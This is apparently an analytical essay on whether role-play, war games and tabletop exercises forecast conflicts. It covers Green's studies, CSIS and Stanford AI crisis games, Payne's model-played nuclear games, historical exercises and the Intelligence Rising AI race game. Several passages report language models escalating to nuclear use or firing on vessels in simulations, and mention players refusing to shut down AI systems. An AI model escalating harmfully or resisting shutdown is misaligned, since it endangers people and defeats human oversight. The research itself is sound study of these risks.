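| Iraq and Syria dispute the water of the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The role-players came first in all eight comparisons. If role-play and game theory were equally good, the probability of role-play winning all eight would be 1 in 2⁸, or 1 in 256, which is the 0.004 that Green reports. Green and Armstrong asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts, including academics, police educators and conflict management practitioners, how accurate each method would be. Their median guess was higher for game theorists, at 50 per cent, than for role-play by novices, at 40 per cent.

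In the supermarket case, the two firms made a long-term commitment. Nine of the twelve groups that acted out the negotiation did the same, but just over half of the game theorists, who had only read about it, expected the firms to agree on a short trial.

### Why role-play did better

Imagining the other side of a dispute has improved forecasts far less than dealing with someone who is playing that side, which fits Schelling's argument well. Armstrong and a colleague found in 1989 that giving readers the role descriptions did not improve their forecasts. In a later study, Green and Armstrong asked people to think through how each party would see the situation before predicting its decision. Across nine conflicts, students were right 33 per cent of the time and naval postgraduates 31 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for chance. Groups that acted out the same conflicts were right 60 per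 cent of the time.

Role-players also work in groups and spend longer on the problem, but neither seems to explain why their forecasts are more accurate. *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, a wider comparison of methods, found no sign that collaboration improved accuracy, and Green found that game theorists who spent longer on a case did no better. The wider comparison also included structured analogies, in which a forecaster lists similar past conflicts and predicts from how they ended, and these forecasts were right 45 per cent of the time. An organiser who can't assemble role-players can therefore get part of the benefit by looking up precedents.

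Several commentators on the 2002 study also suggested that game theorists may forecast some kinds of conflict better than others. In response, Green chose three new cases with an eye to the kinds that researchers had already tried to forecast with game theory, such as disputes over a shared resource or a new competitor. The game theorists improved to 39 per cent on these cases, but the role-players scored 63 per cent. He also split the eight conflicts into the four that game theorists had found easiest and the four they had found hardest. Compared with the game theorists' forecasts, role-play reduced errors by 49 per cent in the easier half and 45 per cent in the harder half, so its advantage did not depend on choosing cases that game theorists find hard.

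Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, argued that the biases in Green's first study favoured game theory. He was not a neutral judge, since he had written four of the six descriptions and supplied much of the role-play data. The game theorists were also an unusual sample, as Green wrote to 558 addresses and got usable answers from 21 people. Of those who declined, ten told him that game theory did not apply to such problems or that he had given them too little information. The result is therefore better evidence of how some game theorists handle a dispute described in two pages than of how well the theory works.

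Green's tests covered only eight conflicts, each between a few human parties with much at stake. Armstrong took several of them from press reports, which tend to cover disputes that end in a striking way. A method that produces dramatic endings might do well on these cases but badly on ordinary disputes that ended uneventfully. Green's check on easy and hard cases does not rule this out.

The results weaken Robert Levine's complaint that stand-ins are poor substitutes for the people they represent. Students with no experience of steel or nursing disputes reproduced the real decisions more often than not. In eight groups, Green cast "natural leaders" as chairman and people good with numbers as finance director or chief planner. Five of the eight matched the steel company's decision, as did five of the nine groups cast at random. But every party in the eight conflicts had humanlike motives,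 so the 62 per cent figure doesn't measure how well someone could play a rogue AI.

The Dutch artists' case shows how repeating a game can help reveal an unlikely outcome. The government gave in to the artists' demands, which only about one reader in twenty expected, but which happened in 4 of the 14 role-plays. An organiser who ran the game once would probably have missed it. With five runs, the chance of seeing it at least once would be about four in five (1 − 0.71⁵ = 0.82). But the organiser would also have seen several outcomes that never happened, and nothing in the games would have distinguished them from the real one.

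### Crisis games with a control group

War games can be run as experiments. Designers randomly assign groups to versions of the same game that differ in one way, then compare what the players do. These experiments measure how people behave in the game. They usually can't be scored for accuracy, as Green scored his role-plays, because there is no real outcome to check against.

*Algorithmic Stability* describes two games that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, ran in early 2023. The 29 players each had at least ten years of national security experience. They advised Green State, a nuclear power whose small ally was in a maritime dispute with Purple State, a nuclear rival. The designers randomly divided the players into two groups. One group knew how Purple's AI capabilities compared with Green's. The other knew that Purple had AI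 in its military and intelligence systems, but not how much Purple relied on it.

The players did not know that the designers had scripted Purple to escalate in every round, whatever Green did. This made the game closer to a tabletop exercise than to a war game, and CSIS uses both names for it. In the first round, each player picked three responses from a menu of 24, graded from 1 to 6 for severity. In the second round, Purple fired missiles at an airfield and a naval base in the allied country, killing four of Green's military advisers. In the third round, it launched conventional strikes across the region, hitting Green's early-warning radars and bomber airfields. The players chose a military response and rated its risk of leading to nuclear escalation.

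CSIS found no statistically significant difference between the groups in the mix of responses they chose, the average severity of those responses, the parts of Purple's military network they wanted to attack, or their ratings of nuclear risk. The only significant difference was in the third round, when the players who lacked information about Purple's AI chose stronger conventional attacks. They argued that this would end the crisis sooner.

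That difference is plausible, but CSIS reports about six comparisons. If they were independent and each had a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 26 per cent (1 − 0.95⁶). CSIS also concludes, from the comparisons that showed no clear difference, that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it. The design can't show this, because both groups faced a rival with AI and differed only in what they knew about it. A proper test would need another group whose rival had no AI, which CSIS recommends adding in future.

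Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, used a larger sample, with 107 national security experts in 21 teams. Their game was set in 2026, when an American carrier group met many small Chinese militia vessels near Taiwan. Each team advised the US president and, in the first move, set the rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied how accurate the weapon was and how well the crew had trained with it. Before the second move, every team learned that the weapon had killed members of the Chinese militia. China then tried either to escalate or to keep things as they were.

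China's posture changed what the human teams did. The crew's training made no detectable difference, and the weapon's accuracy made a difference that was not statistically significant. Officials might be expected to be more cautious with an inaccurate weapon, so the null result would be a useful finding about how people set rules for AI weapons if it held in larger samples. About ten teams on each side of the comparison are too few to establish it.

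The researchers then gave the same game to two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now long superseded. Each model played 80 games, simulating a whole team each time by writing a discussion between six imaginary experts and then choosing their actions. For 13 of the 21 possible actions, the researchers found no significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the human teams chose them. For GPT-4, this was true of 8 actions. With only 21 human teams, the researchers could have missed quite large differences.

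The simulated discussions were also unlike human ones. The imaginary experts made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the prompt asked for argument, a pattern Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what they chose. An organiser hoping that six simulated experts would bring different knowledge to an exercise would have got something closer to a single opinion.

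A small change to the briefing, on the other hand, had a clear effect, though it differed between models. The president's instructions told the players to protect American lives first, protect the ships second and avoid escalation third. When the researchers added these priorities to GPT-3.5's briefing, the model fired on Chinese vessels in about 17 more games out of every 100. It apparently gave the first priority so much weight that it neglected the third. With the same instructions, GPT-4 became less likely to order its forces to hold fire, but no more likely to shoot.

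### Counting games instead of players

Most war games produce fewer observations than they have participants. Lamparth and colleagues had 107 experts, but each team agreed on one response, so the study produced 21 responses to each move. If a retired admiral persuades five teammates to back a plan, counting six votes for it would treat one team's decision as six. The unit of analysis, meaning what counts as one observation, is therefore usually the game or the team.

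The problem is less obvious when players answer separately, as they did for CSIS. Each of the 29 players recorded their own choices, but they had discussed the crisis with the other people in their room and shared a facilitator. If a confident former colonel who favored strong action happened to sit with the players who knew little about Purple's AI, his influence on their choices would look like an effect of their ignorance.

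The standard statistical correction for this treats *n* people in groups of *m* as carrying about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent people, where *ρ* is the share of the variation in their answers that comes from their group. With 29 players in four rooms, *m* is about seven. If 30 per cent of the variation came from the room, the 29 players would carry as much information as about ten independent people. They would count as 29 if none of it did, and as four if everyone in a room always agreed.

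Even this correction overstates the evidence when there are so few rooms. Two exercises with two rooms each make four rooms at most. There are six ways to choose which two of four rooms are informed, so if both uninformed rooms were more aggressive than both informed ones, chance would produce that pattern one time in six. No result from four rooms could therefore reach the usual threshold of one in twenty. Green's comparison of role-play with game theory is stronger because it covered eight separate conflicts and all eight favored the same method. The torpedo experiment on premortems, with about twenty teams, falls between the two in strength.

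A player can be the right unit if each one plays alone against a scripted opponent and never talks to the others. CSIS's scripted rival would have allowed this, but the designers would have lost the discussions, which produced most of what CSIS learned about the players' reasons.

The two sides of a war game are not independent, because each responds to the other's moves. Playing more turns does not solve this problem. A hundred turns of one game detail only one crisis, and an early accident may have shaped all the turns that followed.

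### What the rules do to the players

Language models make it easy to run many war games, and the designers of these games usually publish the prompts and the scoring. The games are therefore useful for studying how much of an outcome comes from the rules. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. He reports that over 21 games and 329 turns, tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for military targets, were used in 95 per cent of games. All-out nuclear war occurred in three games, in two of them because random accidents built into the rules raised a lesser choice to the maximum.

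The 95 per cent figure, or 20 games out of 21, counts games in which either side crossed the line at least once, and a long game gives many opportunities to do so. The average game had about 16 turns, or 31 moves between the two players. If every move had an independent one-in-ten chance of crossing the line, at least one would do so in 96 per cent of games. Players who hold back on nine moves in ten could therefore produce the 95 per cent figure.

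The threshold for tactical nuclear use also doesn't clearly separate use from threats. Payne gave each option a hidden value on a ladder of 30 steps, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war, and he counts everything from 450 upwards as tactical use. But the options at 850 and 950 are only threats against cities. In one game Claude chose the 850 option and explained that this kept it below actual nuclear use. If the count is based on the ladder alone, it includes games where players only made such threats.

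The rules also rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the higher step gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game outright. Nuclear weapons gained extra territory against conventional forces. A threat against cities counted for little until either side had used a nuclear weapon, so players who wanted their threats to count had a reason to use one. Both sides lost forces as the fighting grew, but there was no separate penalty for dead civilians or ruined cities. The players could not see the values of the steps, but they could see after every turn who had gained territory.

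Payne's scenarios added to the pressure. In the alliance scenario, he told both leaders that backing down would make their allies desert them. In another, he told them that failing to strike first meant certain destruction and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In a third, defeat meant the leadership would be imprisoned or executed. Eight of the 30 options were concessions of some kind, and no model chose any of them during the tournament. Payne finds this remarkable and suggests that training may have left the models unable to give in. The simpler explanation is that the models avoided concessions because of these instructions.

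The instructions can't fully explain the results, because the three models behaved differently under the same rules. In the alliance scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and never went beyond a nuclear warning, while Claude and Gemini threatened cities within 16 turns. GPT-5.2 also behaved differently across scenarios, crossing the tactical line in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories they came with, because the first-strike and regime-survival games all had deadlines and also had the most frightening prompts.

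The reply to Payne in War on the Rocks describes the border-crisis trial mentioned earlier, in which AI players used nuclear weapons only after the designers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. The designers had expected escalation from the start. Before changing the objective, they gave that side new tactical nuclear weapons, but the players still found a way to avoid using them. The reply proposes that a game's objectives cause escalation, whereas others had blamed the models' training on decades of writing about nuclear strategy.

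They name two differences between their games and Payne's. Their players had no set goals in the first two versions, and they could write any move they liked, while Payne's players chose from a menu. The table shows which combinations the two sets of games covered.

| | Players choose their own aims | Designers set the aim or stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Players write their own moves | War on the Rocks, first and second versions | War on the Rocks, third version |
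| Players choose from a menu | Neither | Payne |

The top row is the reply's evidence for its theory, since the players wrote their own moves in all three versions and only the third had a set aim. But each version was run just a few times. Suppose the second and third versions were each run twice, with nuclear use in both runs of the third and neither run of the second. As with the four rooms, luck would produce that split one time in six. With three runs each, luck would produce the equivalent split one time in twenty.

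More runs would settle whether the aim mattered in that game, but not what effect a menu has, because the reply never used one. A menu listing ten nuclear options could prompt a player to consider a strike, or it could make a strike seem like an ordinary move. Comparing the reply with Payne's games doesn't isolate the menu's effect, because their scenarios and scoring also differed. Somebody would have to run the missing combination of conditions and hold everything else constant.

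The model's disposition is even harder to separate, because it may appear only under certain rules. A model that has learned from Cold War strategy to treat nuclear weapons as a bargaining tool might escalate only when given an objective to bargain for, in which case both theories would be correct. Telling them apart would require several models, each playing under every combination of aims and move formats. Three models would bring the total to 12 combinations of model, aim and move format. Playing each one 30 times would take 360 games, which would be feasible with AI players but not with human experts.

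When human players in an AI crisis game race ahead or refuse to shut a system down, organisers and readers of the after-action report should check what the players would have lost by doing otherwise. If players were told in the briefing that a country that pauses will lose, they were unlikely to pause.

### How little this says about discovery

Of these studies, Green's provide the best evidence that people can learn something from playing out a conflict that they would not have worked out alone. But he measured which decision the players would reach from a list written before anyone took a role, so a decision nobody had thought of would have had to be recorded as the nearest option. He wrote that the methods' value for generating strategic ideas was outside his study.

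The other experiments have the same limit because they also used fixed options. CSIS offered 24 responses, Lamparth and colleagues 21 actions and Payne 30 steps. Researchers need fixed options to compare games, but such options leave no room for a failure that the designers did not foresee. In the US-China game, the AI weapon did fail, but the researchers had scripted the failure and announced it to every team. The teams showed how they would respond to a known failure but did not have to find one themselves.

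The discussions around the fixed choices were more open. CSIS's players wanted to send extra surveillance aircraft for reassurance, but worried that an automated warning system might mistake them for preparation for an attack. Some pointed out that cutting a rival's communications could leave its AI working from stale information and giving its leaders worse advice. A defence ministry could investigate both of these specific ways a crisis could go wrong. It is unknown whether the game helped players discover real risks they would otherwise have missed, because nobody asked them beforehand what they expected to go wrong, checked their ideas against a real system, or gave a similar group the same hours to think without a game.

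An anecdote at the start of Green's first paper comes closer to showing role-play reveal something that the participants' own analysis had missed. In 1999 the New Zealand government split up its state electricity generator, and a rival company, Contact Energy, wanted to know how the new competitors would behave. Its executives played the managers of the generating companies in a series of trading simulations. They behaved so differently from how they thought the market should and would work that the company ignored the result. A manager later told Green that the role-play had "already foretold the future, as we were to find out to our cost". This is one man's recollection of one exercise, and people tend not to tell such stories about simulations that turned out wrong.

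## What exercises outside AI foresaw and what they missed

Military colleges and emergency agencies held exercises for decades before anyone held one about AI, and in several famous cases the imagined disaster later happened. Unlike experiments, these cases can show whether an exercise gave people years of warning and whether they used it. They are also easy to misread. An exercise may get credit for discovering a weakness when it only dramatised what specialists already knew, and a disaster may be blamed on a lack of imagination when people had foreseen it but failed to act.

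### War with Japan

Between the world wars, officers at the US Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, moved model fleets across a gaming floor. Hoffman, in *America Adapting*, counts 136 of these games, 127 of them against Japan. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the Second World War, said in *An Address to Naval War College* (1960) that so many people had re-enacted the war there, in so many ways, that nothing in it was a surprise. Navy Matters' *War Games* (2013) quotes a version of the remark that makes one exception, for the kamikaze attacks, in which Japanese pilots deliberately crashed into ships.

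The games did prepare the navy for air power. In the 1920s they pointed to the need for large aircraft carriers before the navy had any. Specialists already had the idea, as the navy's General Board had concluded in 1919 that battles in the air would probably precede battles between fleets, but the games let officers work out the consequences. The naval historian Norman Friedman writes for the Hoover Institution that officers who had never flown learned from the games what aircraft could do. He also says that an evaluator's comments on the 1933 game led the chief of naval operations to change the Pacific war plan to the one the navy carried out in 1943–45. If so, this is the clearest example in the five cases of an exercise improving a plan that people then used. It doesn't prove that planners would have missed the change without the game, since no second group worked on the same problem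 without one.

Nimitz's list of exceptions is too short. Hoffman (2016) reports in *The American Wolf Packs* that submarines, with 2 per cent of the navy's manpower, caused 55 per cent of all Japanese shipping losses. The college had barely studied an attack on Japan's merchant ships and had never gamed one. Submarines had a material role in only five of its games, as scouts for the battleships. Everyone at Newport expected a great clash of battle fleets, and years of gaming one strengthened that expectation.

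This was partly a failure of imagination, but the navy also failed to act on what it knew. In 1939, strategists at Newport argued for attacking Japan's shipping lines, and the navy's leaders accepted the need for this well before Pearl Harbor but did not retrain the crews. The fleet considered night attacks too dangerous to practise, although German submarines were already using them successfully. Exercises at sea had also made submarines seem easier for aircraft to find than they were, so one commander threatened to dismiss any captain whose periscope was sighted, and captains learned to hide instead of attack. In 1942 the navy removed more than 30 per cent of its submarine captains.

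The torpedoes ran at least 11 feet deeper than their settings, and the navy took nearly seven months of war to establish this by testing them. Players could not have found this fault in a game on a floor, because finding it required firing a torpedo.

### Bombing North Vietnam

The Pentagon ran the SIGMA war games on Vietnam between 1962 and 1967. The best documented, SIGMA I-64, was held on 6–9 April 1964 to examine whether American air strikes on North Vietnam could keep South Vietnam from collapsing. According to the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Memorandum to Planning Group Members* (1964), it had three teams of about 15 players, two moves and free adjudication, without fixed rules.

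Ford, a CIA officer who attended, recalls in *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam* that by the end of the game the North had been heavily bombed and was still increasing its pressure on the South. The American team could either expand the war and risk bringing in China, or back down and lose credibility. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force, angrily accused the organisers of rigging the game. More senior officials played a repeat in September, with a similar outcome. Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, find the same pattern across the series, despite changes of scenario, rules and players.

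On 19 March 1964, 18 days before the game, a working group of intelligence officers led by Robert Johnson of the State Department had already reported that bombing would not work. They reasoned that the North's leaders cared more about controlling all of Vietnam than about protecting their factories, so threatening the factories would not make them stop. This is the closest the five cases come to a comparison of methods, and ordinary analysis found the same failure as the game.

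The game may still have informed individual players. Schneider and Ganz say George Ball, a senior State Department official, and John McCone, the director of the CIA, both recorded that the games reduced their confidence in bombing. But Ball also obtained the Johnson report later that year, and Ford cites an account in which the report played a major role in confirming his doubts. Nobody can now say how much the games and the report each contributed to Ball's views.

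Admirers of SIGMA I-64 tend to leave out its blind spots. Two CIA officers who played in it complained to McCone that other players made "facile assumptions" about what bombing would achieve and seriously underestimated American and world opinion. The players' fear of Chinese intervention also looks excessive in hindsight, if Ford is right that China was aggressive only in its rhetoric.

The United States began sustained bombing in early 1965, and Ford says the campaign somewhat resembled the American team's course in the game. Ball had asked the secretary of state why they were considering air strikes that a game had shown to be ineffective, but Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the results got past the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, to President Johnson. Officials failed to act on the game's results, but LeMay's complaint deserves more respect than it usually gets, because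 under free adjudication organisers who expect bombing to fail can make it fail. The Johnson report gave reasons that a sceptic could check, so it should have been harder to dismiss, but officials ignored it too.

### Millennium Challenge

In July and August 2002 the US military spent $250 million on Millennium Challenge, an exercise that combined live troops with simulated forces. The U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* lists over 13,500 personnel at 25 locations. The command wanted to test "rapid decisive operations", a concept for winning wars quickly. According to a memo in the National Security Archive's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge* (2002), the organisers defined success as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the concept, so any result short of abandoning it would have counted.

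Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy forces. He kept his intentions partly hidden even from an ambassador who had another role in the exercise, so the game had the separate decision centres that Schelling considered essential. OODA Loop's *Preparing to Fail* recounts that when an American fleet of 16 ships approached the Persian Gulf, he struck first with fast patrol boats and converted civilian craft. By the usual account, he sank the whole fleet and the controllers then refloated it. They later ordered his forces not to shoot down approaching aircraft. *Millennium Challenge 2002* quotes the command's own conclusion that limits on the enemy's free play had grown until "the end state was scripted".

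The danger from small boats was already known. In October 2000, two men in one had blown a hole in the destroyer USS Cole and killed 17 sailors. The exercise added many small craft attacking at once, against a fleet that expected to make the first move. That combination may well have been new to the officers who lost the ships, but a simulated sinking doesn't establish that real boats could have sunk them.

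Van Riper had imagined the attack, so the failure was in what the command did next. Restarting the exercise was reasonable, because thousands of troops still had training to do. Scripting the rest was harder to defend, because the command had presented the exercise as a test of its ideas and the script removed the chance of a second surprise. Van Riper later called on the command to explain publicly how the experiment had influenced the Pentagon's thinking.

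No enemy sank an American fleet with small boats during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The National Security Archive's *Rigged war game exposed US vulnerability low tech warfare* (2024) still quotes a claim that the game's findings foreshadowed the challenges of that invasion "and other conflicts since then". That claim is broad enough to fit nearly any game in which a weaker enemy does well.

### Hurricane Pam

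In July 2004, FEMA and Louisiana officials held a tabletop exercise on a hurricane striking New Orleans. Mother Jones' *Remembering Hurricane Pam* (2005) describes the invented storm, which had winds of 120 miles an hour and pushed water over the city's levees. In the scenario, more than a million people left and over 500,000 buildings were destroyed. Some accounts put the deaths at 60,000, others at between 25,000 and 100,000.

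Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans 13 months later. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Hurricane Katrina* (2006) reports more than 1,500 deaths. Pam's flood forecast was right, which is what people mean when they call the exercise a prophecy, but the 60,000 figure for deaths was about 40 times too high.

Specialists already expected the flood. *Hurricane Pam Exercise* quotes Eric Tolbert, a former senior FEMA official, as saying that New Orleans was "the No. 1 disaster we were talking about", and officials had studied a similar invented storm in 2000. It also notes that officials did not anticipate in either exercise that the levees would fail. This matters because water stops flowing over an intact levee when the surge falls, but keeps pouring through a hole until the levels on both sides are equal.

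The organisers left out a levee breach to save money, not because nobody had thought of one. Senator Susan Collins, quoted in Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006), said that the original plan was to simulate an evacuation from a storm that breached the levees. After FEMA reduced the funding, the organisers chose a milder storm and dropped planning for the evacuation.

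The follow-up session was delayed until July 2005, a month before Katrina, and Collins said the exercise produced no further planning documents before the storm. State and local officials replied that they had used some of its ideas and that these had reduced the harm. *Hurricane Katrina* concludes that Pam and other exercises had warned officials, and that Louisiana should have thought harder about filling the gaps in federal funding. Pam apparently helped mainly by getting officials who already knew about the danger to start writing plans for it.

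### Influenza before Covid-19

In 2016, British officials spent three days responding to a simulated influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. The final report found that the country's preparations could not cope with a severe pandemic. Dan Peters, in *Lloyd: Pandemic simulation kept secret from sector*, reports evidence given to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that central government withheld the lessons from local authorities, which would have had to apply many of them.

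The American exercise, Crimson Contagion, ran for several months in 2019. HuffPost describes a scenario in which tourists carried an influenza virus out of China, officials declared a pandemic after 47 days, and forecasters expected 110 million Americans to fall ill. More than a dozen federal agencies took part, along with several states and hospitals. A draft assessment found the country unprepared, and the *New York Times* reported that the administration did little about many of the lessons.

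Neither finding was strictly new, since the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (2022) found that experts inside and outside government had been warning about such weaknesses for decades. The exercises brought these warnings to people who could have acted on them, and some did. In CNA's *How New Mexico Prepared for COVID-19*, two people who worked on the state's response discuss how Crimson Contagion shaped it.

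Britain failed in both ways. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) found that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, dealt with influenza and paid too little attention to preventing spread. Cygnus also tested the country against influenza, so even carrying out every recommendation would mainly have improved arrangements for that disease. Sally Davies, a former chief medical officer, said she regretted the reliance on an influenza blueprint, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*.

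But British officials had imagined a coronavirus outbreak. Earlier in 2016 they held a smaller exercise called Alice, about an outbreak of MERS, which is caused by a coronavirus. Its report recommended a plan comparing quarantine with self-isolation for people who had been in contact with a case, but the idea did not change the national strategy. The Inquiry also found that governments had not learned enough from past exercises.

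The table sorts the five cases by the two distinctions.

| Exercise | What specialists already knew | What the exercise may have added | What nobody played | What people knew but did not act on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval War College games | Aircraft would matter in fleet battles | A better Pacific war plan | A submarine war on shipping; kamikaze attacks | The need to train crews for that submarine war |
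| SIGMA I-64 | Bombing would probably not stop the North | Doubts among some senior players | The full weight of public opinion | The main finding |
| Millennium Challenge | Small boats could damage warships | A massed first strike by small craft | Whatever the script prevented | The fleet's weakness, for the rest of the exercise |
| Hurricane Pam | A hurricane could flood New Orleans | The beginnings of joint plans | A levee breach, after budget cuts | Unfinished plans for a major storm |
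| Cygnus and Crimson Contagion | Pandemic plans were weak | Wider awareness; some state preparations | A pandemic of another disease | Many of the lessons |

### Prophecies by chance

Scoring these cases would not give a reliable success rate, because they are famous only because something resembling the exercise happened afterwards. *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*, a later press account, calls the 1964 game "eerily prophetic." Journalists have no comparable reason to look up a game about a war that never happened.

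Secrecy makes the selection worse. The Pentagon took 11 years to release part of the Millennium Challenge memo. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) became available through a freedom of information request made in May 2020, when the pandemic had already made the exercise relevant. If people mainly request reports that match the news, the released reports will match the news better than the secret ones do.

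Suppose 100 agencies each draw one card from a pack of 100, with a different disaster on each card, and hold an exercise on the disaster they draw. If five of those disasters happen over the next ten years, five agencies will have rehearsed a disaster that happened, even though they chose their scenarios at random.

Each agency's report also lists 20 findings, such as "departments did not share information" or "supplies ran short". If each finding has a one-in-four chance of fitting any real disaster, whatever the subject, the five lucky reports would each contain about five accurate details. The chance that a given report contains none would be only 0.3 per cent (0.75²⁰). An article about any of them could list several uncanny parallels.

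Now suppose journalists write about all five lucky hits and only three of the 95 misses. A reader who counts the published cases will find five hits out of eight, or 63 per cent, when the true rate is 5 per cent.

Real organisers choose scenarios far more sensibly than a pack of cards drawn at random would, but a good choice should be credited to the knowledge behind it. The Naval War College played war games against Japan because naval planners already considered Japan the most likely enemy. The games themselves deserve credit only for results that the planners had not put into them. The same applies to earlier games that match the AI incidents of 2026.

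Famous cases can also make exercises look worse than they are. If an exercise reveals that a hospital's backup generator is in the basement and the hospital moves it, there is no generator failure to report after the next flood. The record therefore leaves out failures that people found and fixed, as well as predictions that never came true. Nobody knows how many there are of either, so we cannot calculate a success rate from the five cases.

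The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended a regular national pandemic exercise, with findings published within three months, an action plan within six, and all reports kept in a single online archive for people who work on emergencies. A complete archive would let somebody count what the exercises missed. In June 2025 the UK Government (2025) marked the recommendation to publish reports on preparedness as closed, but not the recommendations to hold regular exercises and publish their lessons.

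### What the reviews measured

Reviews of health-emergency exercises avoid some of this selection because they search for studies systematically. In 2017, Skryabina and colleagues published a scoping review, which maps the research on a subject. A later review, *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, combined 86 studies from it with 353 results from a new search. Of these, 118 were read in full and 15 were included. The review selected studies for their relevance to public health agencies, so exclusion does not necessarily mean a study was bad.

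Most of the outcomes in this literature are reports from participants and organisers. One of the 15 studies, by Dausey and colleagues (2007), covered 31 tabletop exercises that RAND researchers had developed with American health departments. The researchers looked for common themes in participants' self-evaluations, evaluation forms, debriefs and after-action reports. This evidence can show how to run an exercise smoothly, but not how many real failures an exercise found, because the people who supplied it had no independent list of failures to check against.

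*Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* reports that, after a more recent tabletop exercise in the Cook Islands and Mongolia, more than 85 per cent of the participants who completed evaluations agreed that they were better prepared for a future emergency. This result is typical and, like the confidence ratings in the premortem experiments, doesn't show whether the participants discovered anything.

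Participants are less enthusiastic when researchers ask directly whether exercises reveal gaps. *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, which covers exercises in Asia, the Middle East and Africa, found that participants gave their lowest ratings to how well the exercises identified key gaps. Countries that had held joint exercises reported that these improved their response to the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, but that may simply be because their officials knew each other better by then.

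A real emergency offers a better test. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* examines how earlier exercises helped the response to a terrorist attack with mass casualties. It distinguishes between what individual staff learn from exercises and the gaps that exercises reveal in an organisation's plans. Such studies will always be scarce because researchers must wait for a real emergency. *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems' Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* notes that the United States had spent well over $20 billion on health security since 2002, but that the evidence of better performance was largely anecdotal, partly because large emergencies are too rare for statistical tests.

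Defence has far more war games, but its records of them are scattered. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Defense Analysis* (2023) that the Pentagon stores information about its games in systems that do not share data with one another. Even an analyst with every security clearance would therefore struggle to assemble a complete set of games and compare their findings with later events. The review also found that none of the five military services had set standard education or qualifications for the people who run the games. About five years after Pentagon leaders began pushing to revive war gaming in 2015, a practitioner wrote in War on the Rocks that "we still don't know if the department's wargames are working".

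## Repeated role-play games of an AI race

Three people have tried to collect the runs of an AI game, Intelligence Rising, and look for patterns, which nobody can yet do with the Pentagon's war games. Players run governments and technology companies that compete to build very advanced AI. Researchers in Oxford and Cambridge first tried the game as an unstructured role-play in 2017 and gave it written rules in 2019. It has since grown into five versions for different audiences, according to *Intelligence Rising*, a page from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The designers wanted to explore plausible futures and raise awareness of catastrophic risk.

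### A turn of Intelligence Rising

Four teams, usually of two or three people each, play the US government, the Chinese government, an American company such as Alphabet and a Chinese one such as Tencent. Each turn covers two years. A full game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*.

The teams negotiate, then each commits to its moves without knowing what the others have chosen for that turn. A team gets two policy actions, which it can write freely, such as passing a law, poaching researchers or blockading Taiwan. The limit makes attention scarce, so a government that spends both actions on winning an election cannot regulate anything that turn.

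Each team also divides its research capacity among projects on a technology track. The track has one lane for language and modelling the world, and another for reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error. At the fourth and highest level, a team can build what the designers call radically transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Earlier advances bring new products and "concerns", which are harmful side effects that the designers wrote beforehand and that players can try to reduce.

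The facilitator resolves all the moves at once, using dice, personal judgement and each team's scores for soft power (influence), hard power (military force), cyber power and budget. Teams can keep moves secret, and the facilitator resolves those privately. In a typical turn, China might try to hack Alphabet's network while Alphabet announces a programme of safety research. If the attack succeeds, China learns what Alphabet has built, and Alphabet may not discover the attack until much later.

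A US presidential election takes place every second turn, and the facilitator decides it with a die after considering unemployment, foreign interference and similar factors. A score for global stability starts at 7 out of 10 and may fall to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. A team that builds radically transformative AI must roll again to find out whether the system is safe, and if it isn't, the story ends badly for everyone.

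### What three facilitators remember

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* covers 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, run between September 2020 and July 2024. Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher facilitated them. Their co-author Alexander Saeri, who was not a facilitator, gave each of them notes on their own games. Each facilitator then wrote separate answers to three questions: what decision-makers should know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines recur, and how running the game had changed their own views. Saeri then brought the facilitators together to group their answers.

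They agreed on 12 groups of recurring storylines. Technology companies almost always start racing when research is public. The companies lecture governments about safety while neglecting it themselves, and most teams deceive somebody. Governments react to the last problem instead of preparing for the next one. Towards the end of a game, the losing side often attacks the winning side, and in a few games somebody used nuclear weapons.

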